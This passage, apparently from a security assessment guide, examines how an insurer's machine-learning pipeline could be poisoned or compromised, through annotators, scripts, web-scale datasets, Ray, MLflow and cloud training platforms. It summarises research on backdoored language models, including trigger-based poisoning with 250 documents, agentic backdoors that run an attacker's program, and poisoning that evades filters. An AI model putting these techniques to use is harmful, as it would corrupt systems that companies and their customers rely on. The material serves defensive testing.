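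Without any attack, the detector missed 9.9% of pedestrians who were fairly large and mostly visible. Poisoning raised this to 21.7%, or to 12.8% with the defences in place. The two image attacks together raised it to 61.4%, or to 22.8% with the defences. The defences made the detector slightly worse in normal use, raising its miss rate to 11.4%. They helped much less against poisoning in the broadest test group, which included small and partly hidden pedestrians. In that group, they reduced the miss rate under attack only from 44.1% to 41.6%.

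These experiments test training techniques and provide little evidence about the rest of the framework. Zhang and colleagues say the defences implement two of the ten controls: adversarial training (training on deliberately altered examples) and input validation. The second is doubtful, because the paper defines input validation as detecting and rejecting bad records, but the techniques it uses, stopping training early and pasting pieces of different images together, don't reject any. The experiments did not test encryption, access control, digital signatures, multi-factor login, audit logs or the controls that keep the system available. Of these, access control and logs probably matter most for the insurer.

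The evaluation also does not show whether STRIDE helped. A team could have chosen the same defences from the research literature without drawing a diagram, and no second team analysed the system by another method. Early stopping combined with adversarial training sometimes did as well as the full set of defences, or better. The experiments also did not test poisoning rates below 5%, and someone who favours a friend's garage would change far fewer of the insurer's labels than that. Ten percent of the labels would be 200,000 records, the entire work of four annotators.

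Another weakness of STRIDE, according to *TRACE*, is that its categories leave out who the actor is and whether the action was authorised. This would matter at the insurer, because an annotator who mislabels a claim is authorised to label it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* reports that STRIDE, when applied to a test system for power-grid measurements, was effective for single components but could miss threats that arise only from interactions between components. The notebook path is a threat of this kind. A variant of STRIDE examines interactions instead of elements, but only one connection at a time, and the notebook path has four.

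Some newer versions adapt the categories to machine learning. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) usefully expands tampering to include the contamination of training data. However, it redefines elevation of privilege as jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its restrictions, instead of gaining administrator rights on a computer. A team that took this literally would have no category for the analyst who gains the job role's permissions. Keeping both meanings would be safer.

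### Starting from the intruder's side

Bader, who works for the consultancy CGI in France, starts from what an intruder could attack. The methodology covers data ingestion, training, the finished model files and the live service, then the infrastructure that connects them. For each stage, it lists the targets and the techniques that work on them, and describes a scenario that ends with the technical and business damage.

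Unlike the SecMLOps matrix, the scenarios cross components. In one, a company has a model that detects forged identity documents. An outsider proposes a change to one of the company's public code repositories, and the automated build runs the outsider's code with access to secret keys. The keys also open the storage for production models, so the outsider replaces the detector with a version that accepts any forged document whose photo contains a particular pattern. A matrix would spread this attack over several rows, each perhaps rated medium. In the permission graph, it is a single path from anyone on the internet to the production model, and the assessor could find it before a penetration test begins.

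Bader's scenarios include precise figures, such as a 15% bias in sales forecasts, but no measurements to support them, so they are best read as illustrations. A tester working from a list of techniques also can't tell when the work is complete, whereas gaps in a matrix are easy to see as empty cells. The insurer could use the matrix to check for omissions and the permission paths to choose which intrusions to try.

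It should add the labelling work to the list itself. Bader's targets at the data stage are upload interfaces, message queues, processing scripts and storage, but not annotators or their tools. A tester who followed the list closely could spend weeks on the insurer's systems without looking at what the 40 annotators can change.

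## Assessing who can read and change the training data

Most security teams already know how to stop outsiders from reading customer records, so the assessor should start by asking who can change them. At the insurer, every weekly classifier is trained on a false label until somebody removes it, and the permission search found 69 people who could have added one.

### Following one record

The assessor follows one record from its source to the training set to find the points where someone could alter the data. For example, a claimant fills in a form for a dented car door and attaches the garage's estimate. A script picks the claim for labelling, an annotator marks it "pay", and a cleaning script converts it to the common format. The claim then sits in the data store until the weekly training job loads it. At each step, the assessor asks who can add, change or delete records, and how many records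 they can affect.

The claimant and the garage write the claim's text, and the annotator sets its label. None of them can change both. The simplest backdoor in a classifier needs both a trigger in the text and a wrong label. A garage owner could put the same odd phrase in every estimate, but honest annotators would still label those claims on their merits. An annotator who is a friend of the owner could supply the wrong labels needed to complete the backdoor.

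The insurer's labelling tool assigns each annotator 50,000 claims and sets no other limit. An annotator could change all 50,000 labels in one night, and nobody else checks them. How much this helps one garage depends on how the tool assigns claims. If it assigns them at random, each of the 40 annotators gets about 2.5% of any garage's claims, or about 25 for a garage with 1,000. If annotators can choose their own claims, one person could label all 1,000. The assessor therefore needs to see the assignment rule, which an access list does not contain.

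A cleaning script can change more of the training data than any annotator can, because it processes all 2 million records. A one-line change could drop all of the garage's claims that annotators marked "investigate". The only claims from the garage left in the training data would then be good ones, although every remaining label would be correct. A code reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the change if the script is in the shared repository, but no chance if it is in somebody's notebook.

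Anyone who can write to the data store, including the 25 analysts who reach it through the job role, can edit records after the annotators and scripts have finished. The best time for an attacker to do this is between the last data check and the start of the training job. The assessor should ask how long that gap is and how the job verifies that it is loading the checked records.

User feedback is easy to miss because people rarely think of it as data entry. If an insurer lets claims handlers overrule a classifier and adds their corrections to the next training set, every handler has write access to the training data. For language models, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and votes. The user prompts the model until some of its answers contain a false claim, then votes for those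 answers, and training on the votes reinforces them. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts, insecure coding habits and false financial news. Feedback can also be misleading when no one intends an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

### Data from the public web

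The insurer collects no data from the web, but the publisher of its base model may well have. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known work on this route. It examines how an attacker could get bad data into a large public dataset.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In a private test on LAION-400M, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases.

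The other way is to edit Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of itself twice a month and copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the false text stays in the published copy even if a moderator removes it from the live site an hour later. Without editing any articles themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could be poisoned this way, ignoring blocks on suspicious accounts. They also searched for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a dataset, and found none.

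Since 2023, six of the image datasets have added hashes, checksums that users can compare to see whether an image is still the original. But attackers may no longer need to buy a domain or time an edit, because they could post comments on web pages instead. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, had comments. About 72% of simulated comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in a dataset would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages.

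Automated posting could do that, although the estimate comes from one public set of filters and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites. They also trained models on text in which 0.1% was comments praising one company over its rival. The share of tests in which the largest model favoured that company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%, but ordinary fine-tuning afterwards cut this 19-point gap to less than 3.

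Deliberately false data has reached public datasets, though mostly as protest. Some website owners run tools that feed endless generated pages, or wrong text and code, to the programs that collect training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a cleaned dataset that developers use directly. It did not find that any model had changed as a result. The paper's test of a public code filter is more worrying for an assessor. Two thirds of one tool's code samples contained errors or invented facts, yet the filter passed 93.6% of the samples, against 95.0% of real code, because it checks whether text looks like code and cannot check whether the code is correct.

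The insurer cannot inspect the data behind its base model. In joint guidance from May 2025, the NSA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and other agencies advise companies to ask the developer for assurances about data sources and a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data. These are worth asking for, but a developer that never checked for compromised data can truthfully certify that it knows of none. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, takes the safer view that any large dataset may contain hostile material.

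### How many poisoned records an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The usual amount of training data was 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Some of the smaller models got half or twice the usual amount.

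Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

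Fine-tuning is closer to what the insurer does, and there too the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack worked. This result casts doubt on the government guidance's advice that, when there are few poisoned examples, clean data should be added to outnumber them. In another experiment, though, further training on clean text after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

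Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It is also unclear whether the number stays constant above 13 billion weights. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting access to the data, since someone who could get one web page into a dataset could make the page longer. The insurer's annotators already have that access. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data, but say the feasibility of this route has been studied less than that of poisoning through the web.

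Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later addressed one of these gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which are programs that carry out commands on a computer. The trigger was a folder name containing a particular company's name, and it was meant to make the model download and run an attacker's program. With the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. On an ordinary test without the trigger, the poisoned models never ran the attacker's program, and their general ability matched that of clean models.

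That result required poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that some attacks still succeeded at 0.0005%, roughly the amount Souly's team used. They also found that larger models were easier to poison, but this may depend on the method. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a plain form of poisoning worked reliably in a model with half a billion weights and much less well in one three times the size.

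Figures for other kinds of training vary even more. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to plant a backdoor in a program that recognises spoken commands, while its normal accuracy stayed near 95%. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels in preference data, where people mark the better of two answers. At the insurer, 0.3% would be 6,000 labels, or 12% of one annotator's work. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the success of attacks in an earlier benchmark varied substantially with the training procedure, the model's design and the dataset. The insurer can find its own threshold only by repeating its poisoning test with, say, 50, 250 and 1,000 false labels and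 checking which classifiers change their decisions.

### What a random check can find

Many companies check label quality by having someone review a random sample. To see how well this works against an attack, suppose the insurer's attacker needs 250 records. This number is only an illustration, because it comes from language models that learned to write gibberish, and nobody has measured it as a threshold for classifiers.

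If a share p of the records is poisoned and the reviewer checks n records at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned record is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is 250 divided by 2 million, or 0.000125. A sample of 1,000 has about a 12% chance of including a poisoned record, and a sample of 10,000 about 71%. For a 95% chance, the insurer has to check about 24,000 records. At one minute each, that takes 400 hours, and the classifier is retrained every week.

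The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned record they see, but they probably won't. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that, in preference data, honest annotators also make mistakes on difficult cases and differ systematically from one another. If the insurer's reviewers recognise one poisoned record in ten, they need a sample of about 240,000 records.

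Even finding a bad label does not reveal an attack, because honest annotators also make mistakes. If they get 2% of labels wrong, the sample of 24,000 contains about 480 honest mistakes and three poisoned records, and a reviewer who corrects all of them has no reason to think that three were deliberate. A random check measures label quality well, but a company should not count it as a defence against poisoning.

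Checking each annotator separately saves work only when somebody already suspects a particular annotator. If all 250 false labels come from one person, they are 0.5% of that person's 50,000 labels, and a sample of about 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the insurer does not know which annotator to check, it has to sample 600 records from each of the 40, which is 24,000 records again.

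A computer can count all 2 million labels, though, so the insurer can look for patterns without sampling. Suppose annotators mark 70% of claims "pay", and one annotator has marked all 25 claims from a certain garage that way. The probability of this by chance is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. With 1,000 garages of that size and 40 annotators, there are 40,000 pairs to compare, so about five would look just as suspicious even if every annotator were honest. An investigator can look into five cases in a day or two. But the method only works if someone thinks to group the labels by garage. It would miss an annotator who favoured claims with a certain phrase in the description.

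### Controls on changes to the data

An assessor should verify each of the six controls below rather than accept a statement that it exists. Each control leaves some record of its operation, and a tester can try to defeat it on a copy of the pipeline.

| Control | Evidence to ask for | Test | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot: a read-only copy of the data for one training run | The snapshot behind a named model, and every account that can write to it | Try to change a record from each of those accounts, and from an analyst's notebook | Poison already in the data when the company made the copy |
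| Hash: a checksum of the data | Who computed it, when, where it is kept, and a log of each comparison | Change one label and start training; the job should stop | False data from before the hashing, or an attacker who can replace both data and hash |
| Digital signature: proof of which key approved the data | The list of people and programs that hold keys | Submit a change with a withdrawn key | False data from someone with a valid key |
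| Per-contributor limit | The settings, and a log of refused changes | Exceed the limit from one account, then from two together | Small changes, or several people working together |
| Lineage record: where each record came from and what happened to it | The sources, scripts and labelling accounts behind one deployed model | Pick a label and trace it to a person; then list every model trained on that person's labels | A false record with an accurate history |
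| Anomaly filter: a program that flags unusual records | Its catch rate on planted records, and what staff did about recent alerts | Plant false labels and count how many it flags | Poison that resembles normal data |

A hash proves only that data has not changed since somebody hashed it. If the insurer hashes its labels after the annotators submit them, the hash will not reveal labels that were already false. A hash also detects nothing unless a program checks the data against it. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face datasets that came with hashes, and only one script per dataset checked the hashes.

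Strict hash checks can reject usable web data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the rest had probably just been resized or saved in a new format, but a downloader that required a match would have rejected them all. The insurer can stop the run at the first mismatch because it stores its own claims, and nothing should alter them between snapshot and training.

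The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that each person sign the changes they make. It also tells companies to check the database's certificate before every training run and abort the run if the check fails. At the insurer, all 40 annotators share the labelling tool's role, so the tool would sign for all of them and a signature would not identify the annotator who made the change. The insurer has to give the annotators separate keys or have the tool keep a protected log of who set each label.

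That log is also the start of a lineage record. The guidance suggests an append-only ledger, which nobody can edit afterwards without leaving a trace. Lineage makes tampering much easier to clean up, though it doesn't prevent it. If the insurer learns in June that an annotator has been favouring a garage since March, it can remove that person's labels, retrain, and list the claims it paid using the affected classifiers. Without lineage, it would have to distrust all 2 million labels.

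Per-contributor limits are probably the cheapest improvement for this insurer. If each annotator could label at most 20 claims from any one garage, an attacker who wanted 250 false labels for that garage would need 13 annotators. A limit on each annotator's total labels would help little, since honest annotators label thousands of claims. The insurer could also send a random 5% of claims to a second annotator, which would reach about 12 of the 250 false labels. Somebody would need to sort the disagreements between annotators by garage, because 12 disagreements about one garage are hard to overlook when grouped together but would probably go unnoticed among all the ordinary ones.

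The evidence on anomaly filters is mixed. For spoken commands, the filter in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* removed more than 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the good data. In one test, however, removing 99% of the poison still left 54 poisoned recordings, and an attack needs a few dozen.

Filters have done much worse on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of several filters on poisoned question-and-answer pairs from outside contributors. Most configurations caught none of them, and the best scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means catching all the poison with no false alarms. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the poisoning could survive even when defenders knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was for, and had a language model remove suspicious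 records or rewrite every answer.

*TraceGuard* (2026) convincingly explains why filters can miss poisoning attacks. Most filters judge each record by itself, while an attack depends on the combined effect of many records that share a pattern. One claim from the garage with the label "pay" is normal, so a filter that checks one claim at a time has no reason to flag it.

Slow attacks cause a similar problem. The government guidance says that gradual changes in a system's accuracy or performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, but an annotator who adds five false labels a week will have added 250 after 50 weeks without causing an abrupt change. The insurer should compare each snapshot with last week's and with one from several months earlier.

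### Who can read the training data

A standard review usually covers read access to the main data store. It is more likely to miss the copies in analysts' notebooks and in training jobs' temporary files, where the original's permissions do not apply.

To find the copies, the assessor can add an invented claim with an unusual name to the data store, wait two or three training cycles, and search the company's storage for the name, including notebooks, caches, logs and backups. The assessor then asks the data team to delete the claim and searches again, which tests whether the insurer could honour a real customer's deletion request. The search will miss copies on encrypted disks and private laptops, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

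Frozen snapshots protect the data against changes, but an insurer that keeps one for each weekly model has 52 more copies of its customers' medical and financial details after a year. The assessor should ask how long the insurer needs the snapshots, who can read them and how it removes one person's records from them. It may be enough to keep older snapshots in a separate store that the analysts cannot read. The guidance also recommends securely erasing any drive that held training data before reusing it.

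The assessor next considers how much of each record a reader needs. An annotator has to see the damage and the estimate, but not the claimant's name or bank account. The guidance recommends masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic invented ones. To test the masking, the assessor can log in as an annotator, open 100 claims and try to work out who the claimants are. Masking usually works well on fields such as names and account numbers, but is less reliable on free text, where a claimant may have written about an operation or named a neighbour.

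The trained model can also reveal its training data. A language model is trained to predict the exact words of its examples, and it may memorise some of them, particularly passages that occur many times. A user who types the start of such a passage may then get the rest. The claims classifier can't repeat a claim because it produces only a decision, perhaps with a score. The insurer still faces a fairly small leak, because models are often more certain about records they trained on than about new ones. Someone who already has a copy of a claim may therefore be able to tell from the score whether it was in the training set.

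The danger would grow if the insurer fine-tuned a language model on its claim files. To test for memorisation, the assessor would add invented customers to a copy of the training data, some once and some ten times, fine-tune the model on it, and prompt the model with the beginning of each invented record. If the model completes an invented policy number, it could do the same with a real one. If it doesn't, other prompts might still work. Removing duplicates before fine-tuning reduces the risk. Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, gives a mathematical guarantee, but the guidance warns that it can make the model less accurate. The guidance also says that companies should generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. By the same reasoning, a model fine-tuned on claim files needs the same protection as the files.

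Someone with only write access may be able to read some of the training data through the model. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack in which contributors who cannot see the rest of a company's fine-tuning data add examples that make the finished model reveal private parts of it. If the insurer ever used outside contributors to fine-tune a model, the permission graph would need an edge from each contributor, through the model, to the data that the others supplied.

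## Assessing the training environment

Someone who controls a training job can change the data, the code and the finished model in one night, whereas an annotator can change only labels. At the insurer, a scheduler begins the weekly run on Sunday evening. It fetches the training code from a repository, starts a cloud computer and runs the code there under the job role. The code loads the labelled claims, sends its accuracy figures to an experiment tracker and saves the new classifier in artifact storage. The analysts' notebooks connect to most of the same systems.

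The permission graph shows who can reach each of these systems according to their settings. The assessor next looks for credentials stored in the systems themselves, because someone who finds a password in a file may be able to use it to gain access that the settings don't show.

### What the attackers needed

X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to attack them as a criminal would, published two studies of training platforms in 2025. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson attacked the cloud services Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* adds attacks on Amazon's SageMaker and the experiment tracker MLflow, and shows how an intruder moves from one component to the next. Hawkins reports that the team has carried out the second study's attacks for clients.

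Every attack in the two studies starts with a valid login or key. Intruders commonly find these on shared drives, internal wikis, employees' computers and public code repositories, or get them by phishing. They then mostly use the platform's normal functions, so a vulnerability scanner may find nothing.

| Starting access | Permission needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A data scientist's stolen Azure login | Opening that person's notebooks | A password in a notebook opens the MLflow server, and the intruder copies its models |
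| A token for the code repository, found on a shared drive | Changing project code | The training system runs the altered code, and the intruder controls the SageMaker computer |
| Amazon keys in a public repository | Full control of SageMaker | The intruder attaches a startup script to a notebook and controls its computer |
| Amazon keys in a public repository | Read-only access to SageMaker and file storage | The intruder copies registered models |
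| Stolen Amazon keys | Reading SageMaker, reading and writing file storage | The intruder replaces a registered model's file, and code in it runs on deployment |
| A BigML key in a public repository | Whatever the key allows | The intruder copies private training data |

For the Amazon attacks, Hawkins lists the minimum permissions as Amazon's predefined permission sets, which are broad. The set for writing to storage covers all of a company's storage, but replacing one model requires write access to only one folder. An assessor who searches only for accounts with the named sets will therefore miss accounts with narrower permissions that could still carry out the attack.

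The studies show that these attacks are possible but do not measure how often they happen. Hawkins does not give the number of clients or failed attempts, and IBM sells this kind of test. In the notebook attack, the intruder had gained high privileges on the company's internal network before reaching the data scientist's computer, so the company had more at risk than its models.

Hawkins recommends giving everyone who works with training systems the same protections as a database administrator: a separate account for that work, multi-factor login and tokens that expire. At the insurer, this would apply to all 25 analysts who can start jobs. Stopping most of them from using the job role would take less work.

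### Code repository and notebooks

The scheduler runs whatever code the repository supplies. In Hawkins's repository attack, the intruder ran code on the cloud computer without having to break into it, by changing a project file, which lists the steps of a run. The training system automatically fetched and ran the new version.

To test for this, the assessor uses an analyst's account on a copy of the pipeline and adds a line to the weekly script that writes a harmless word to the log. If the word appears after the next run and nobody else approved the change, everyone who can edit the script controls the job role. The assessor then repeats the test with the project file, because a reviewer who reads the training code carefully may skip the configuration. The insurer can fix both problems by letting the scheduler run only versions of the script and project file that a second person has approved.

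Repositories can also contain passwords. Deleting a password from the current version leaves it in the older ones, so the assessor searches the whole history, and the company replaces any password the assessor finds.

Passwords are probably more common in notebooks, since analysts write notebooks for their own use and few people review them. A notebook file also saves the output of its code, which might be a table of customers' claims. The assessor can log in as an ordinary analyst, check which colleagues' notebooks that account can open, and search them for passwords and personal data.

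Hawkins advises fetching passwords from a secret manager, a service that stores them in encrypted form. This keeps passwords out of the notebook file and lets the company change them in one place, but anyone who controls the notebook can usually still fetch them.

A notebook also runs code that its user did not write. *Towards Secure MLOps* mentions malicious scripts hidden in notebooks that people shared on Google Colab, a free online service. SageMaker lets administrators attach a script that runs each time a notebook's computer starts, and in Hawkins's attack this script gave the intruder full administrator rights on that computer. The assessor should read any startup scripts already in place and find out who can edit them.

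Hawkins also advises restricting the network addresses that can connect to notebooks, running notebooks without administrator rights, limiting how long code can run, and using a virtual environment. The last item needs checking, because the Python feature called a virtual environment only keeps package versions apart. It does not confine a malicious program, so it adds very little security.

### The scheduler and ShadowRay

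A scheduler is designed to run code that other people submit, so the assessor mainly needs to know who can submit it. The best-documented attacks on training systems exploited a scheduler that accepted code from anyone.

Ray is an open-source framework for running a program across a cluster of computers. Users send code to its job service, which originally had no login. In late 2023 security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four and disputed the fifth, the missing login. It argued that Ray is supposed to run the code it receives and that users should follow the documentation and keep it on a closed network. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the missing login as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and the label "disputed".

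In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers were exploiting Ray's lack of a login, a flaw it named ShadowRay. Many scanners ignore disputed vulnerability entries, so their users had no warning. Oligo, which sells software for detecting attacks on running systems, found hundreds of hacked clusters, most of them already running the attackers' cryptocurrency miners or remote-control programs. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* uses the same name for the attacks and dates them from September 2023 to March 2024.

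The hacked machines held passwords for production databases, keys to cloud accounts, and tokens that would have let an attacker overwrite companies' models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Oligo estimated that the computers at risk were worth almost a billion dollars. *Towards Secure MLOps* wrongly reports this as more than $1 billion worth of stolen data.

A second group of attackers was active in November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, counted more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count covers exposed servers, whether or not they were hacked, and includes some decoys set up to attract attackers. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to start their programs on every computer in a cluster. They used only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, and Ray's dashboard showed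 graphics processors as idle while a miner was using them. One hacked server had access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

Both Oligo reports warn that attackers could have stolen or altered models, but neither describes an altered one. This is not surprising, since attackers who mine cryptocurrency on someone else's computers want to go unnoticed. But their access would have let them change a training run.

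Ray has had an optional login since version 2.52.0, released in November 2025. The login is off by default, and when someone registered this as a new vulnerability, the catalogue withdrew the entry. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, a page in the US government's vulnerability database, it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. The original entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), was still marked as disputed in August 2026.

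According to Ray's current documentation, the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. All users of a cluster share one token, which does not expire. The insurer therefore couldn't use it to tell analysts apart, and would have to change the token for everyone to shut out a former employee.

In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited a different flaw in Ray, already fixed in version 2.52.0, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Anyscale's Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that if a developer running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious web page, the attacker could run commands on that laptop. The page reached Ray through the developer's browser, so the attack worked even if the laptop could not be reached from the public internet. Version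 2.54.0 later fixed another flaw, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-27482 Detail*, that let a web page or someone else on the same network delete jobs.

The insurer's main scheduler may well be up to date, but an experiment that a data scientist left running could be using an old version of Ray. The assessor looks for such installations in notebooks, laptops and the software images used to start new machines. At each one, the assessor tries to submit a harmless job without logging in, first from the internet, then from an ordinary office computer and from a notebook. The assessor then logs in as each type of user, submits the job again and records the role it runs under.

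### The compute instance

During the run, the compute instance (the rented computer) holds the labelled claims, the training code and the job role's credentials. Its environment variables, which are settings that programs can read while they run, may also contain passwords for other systems. Hawkins reports that these variables often include credentials for the experiment tracker or a company's main data stores.

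The assessor runs a job on the copy of the pipeline to list every file, variable and system the job can reach, then compares the list with what the run needs. The insurer's run needs to read the claims, the base model and the code, save its cleaned records and one new model, and send figures to the tracker. It does not need to overwrite labels or open the customer database, so permission to do either is a finding.

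Most of the software on the instance comes from outside the company. Chainguard's *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026) counted 269 packages and 161 known vulnerabilities in one version of the ready-made image for PyTorch. Chainguard sells a smaller alternative. Its count also does not measure how many of these vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit during a training run. A standard review would report all 161, and a busy team might spend weeks on updates while the training job still has access to a database password it never uses.

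Hawkins also recommends shutting down idle instances automatically, deleting unneeded ones and turning off remote-login services. An intruder then has fewer machines to use and less time on each.

### The experiment tracker

An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each run so that data scientists can compare models. It can also give extensive access to other systems, although companies tend to treat it as just a record of measurements. CrowdSec, a security company, points out that a server running the experiment tracker MLflow has credentials for file storage and a database, and often for the computers that train and serve models. CrowdSec found that 34% of the organisations attackers targeted were small offices, and it takes this as a sign that these servers are often single machines set up for one project.

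Several flaws in MLflow's login became public in 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a default password that let an attacker log in as administrator. The vendor learned of the flaw in October 2025, and the advisory, updated a year later, lists 3.16.1 as the fixed version.

Two further entries describe functions that stayed open even after a company had turned on the login. *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that anyone on the network could submit, read and cancel jobs without a password. An attacker could run commands this way only if the company had enabled job execution and allowed a job that could run them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) reports that in versions up to 3.9.0, the login protected only one group of functions in part of the server, so outsiders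 could also insert false records into experiments.

Checking the settings is not enough to find flaws like these. A reviewer of the insurer's configuration would have correctly noted that the login was on. The assessor should call each of the tracker's functions without a password, then with the default password, and then as a user who should be able to see only one project.

An experiment tracker usually accepts whatever figures a training run sends it. If an insurer approves each new classifier on its recorded accuracy, anyone who can write to the tracker can make a bad model look good. To test this, the assessor submits a run with an invented accuracy of 99% and checks whether the approval process recalculates the accuracy by testing the model.

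### Artifact storage

A model registry may store only a record of each model and keep the files in ordinary cloud storage. In Hawkins's SageMaker attack, the intruder could read the registry but not change it. The intruder needed only write access to the storage to replace a model's file, and the registry still listed the same model afterwards.

Suppose three people at the insurer may approve a model in the registry. Their approval means little if others can change the file afterwards. Every run saves a classifier to the storage, so the job role needs write access there. The 25 analysts who can use that role can therefore replace an approved classifier without using the registry.

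Code inside a model file can run when a service loads the file, so an intruder who replaces the file can take control of the live service as well as cause wrong decisions. To check that deployment rejects unapproved files, the assessor works on the copy of the pipeline and uses each account that can write to the storage to replace an approved file with an older, harmless classifier. The assessor then tries to deploy the classifier, and the deployment should stop. The insurer could also let training jobs add files but not overwrite them, and keep approved models in a separate store where jobs cannot write.

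Hawkins advises deleting old model artifacts, which leaves less to steal. But after a poisoning, the insurer would need the affected classifiers to find out which claims they misclassified. A separate archive that neither analysts nor jobs can open would serve both purposes.

### Limiting what a compromised job can do

Some attacks will get past these checks, for example inside a package that the training code installs. Isolation, short-lived credentials and limits on outbound network traffic reduce what the attacker can do next.

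Job isolation prevents one job from reading or changing another's files, memory or credentials. According to Ray's security guidance, the framework does not isolate jobs that share a cluster and leaves this to whoever runs the platform. Red Hat, for example, offers a platform that puts network isolation, login and user permissions around Ray clusters by default. These controls protect a cluster from outsiders, but jobs inside it can still interfere with each other.

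Companies run different jobs on the same cluster because graphics processors are expensive. If an analyst's experiment shares a cluster with the insurer's weekly run, a malicious package in the experiment may be able to steal the job role's credentials. Containers separate jobs with little overhead by giving each program its own view of the machine's files and processes. But containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, and a flaw there can let a program escape its container. Virtual machines are safer because each has its own operating system. The weekly run matters enough to have its own cluster, which the insurer can delete after each run.

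To test isolation, the assessor starts two jobs under different accounts, gives one an invented password and a marked file, and has the other look for them. The jobs should also run one after the other on the same machine, because the first may leave temporary files behind.

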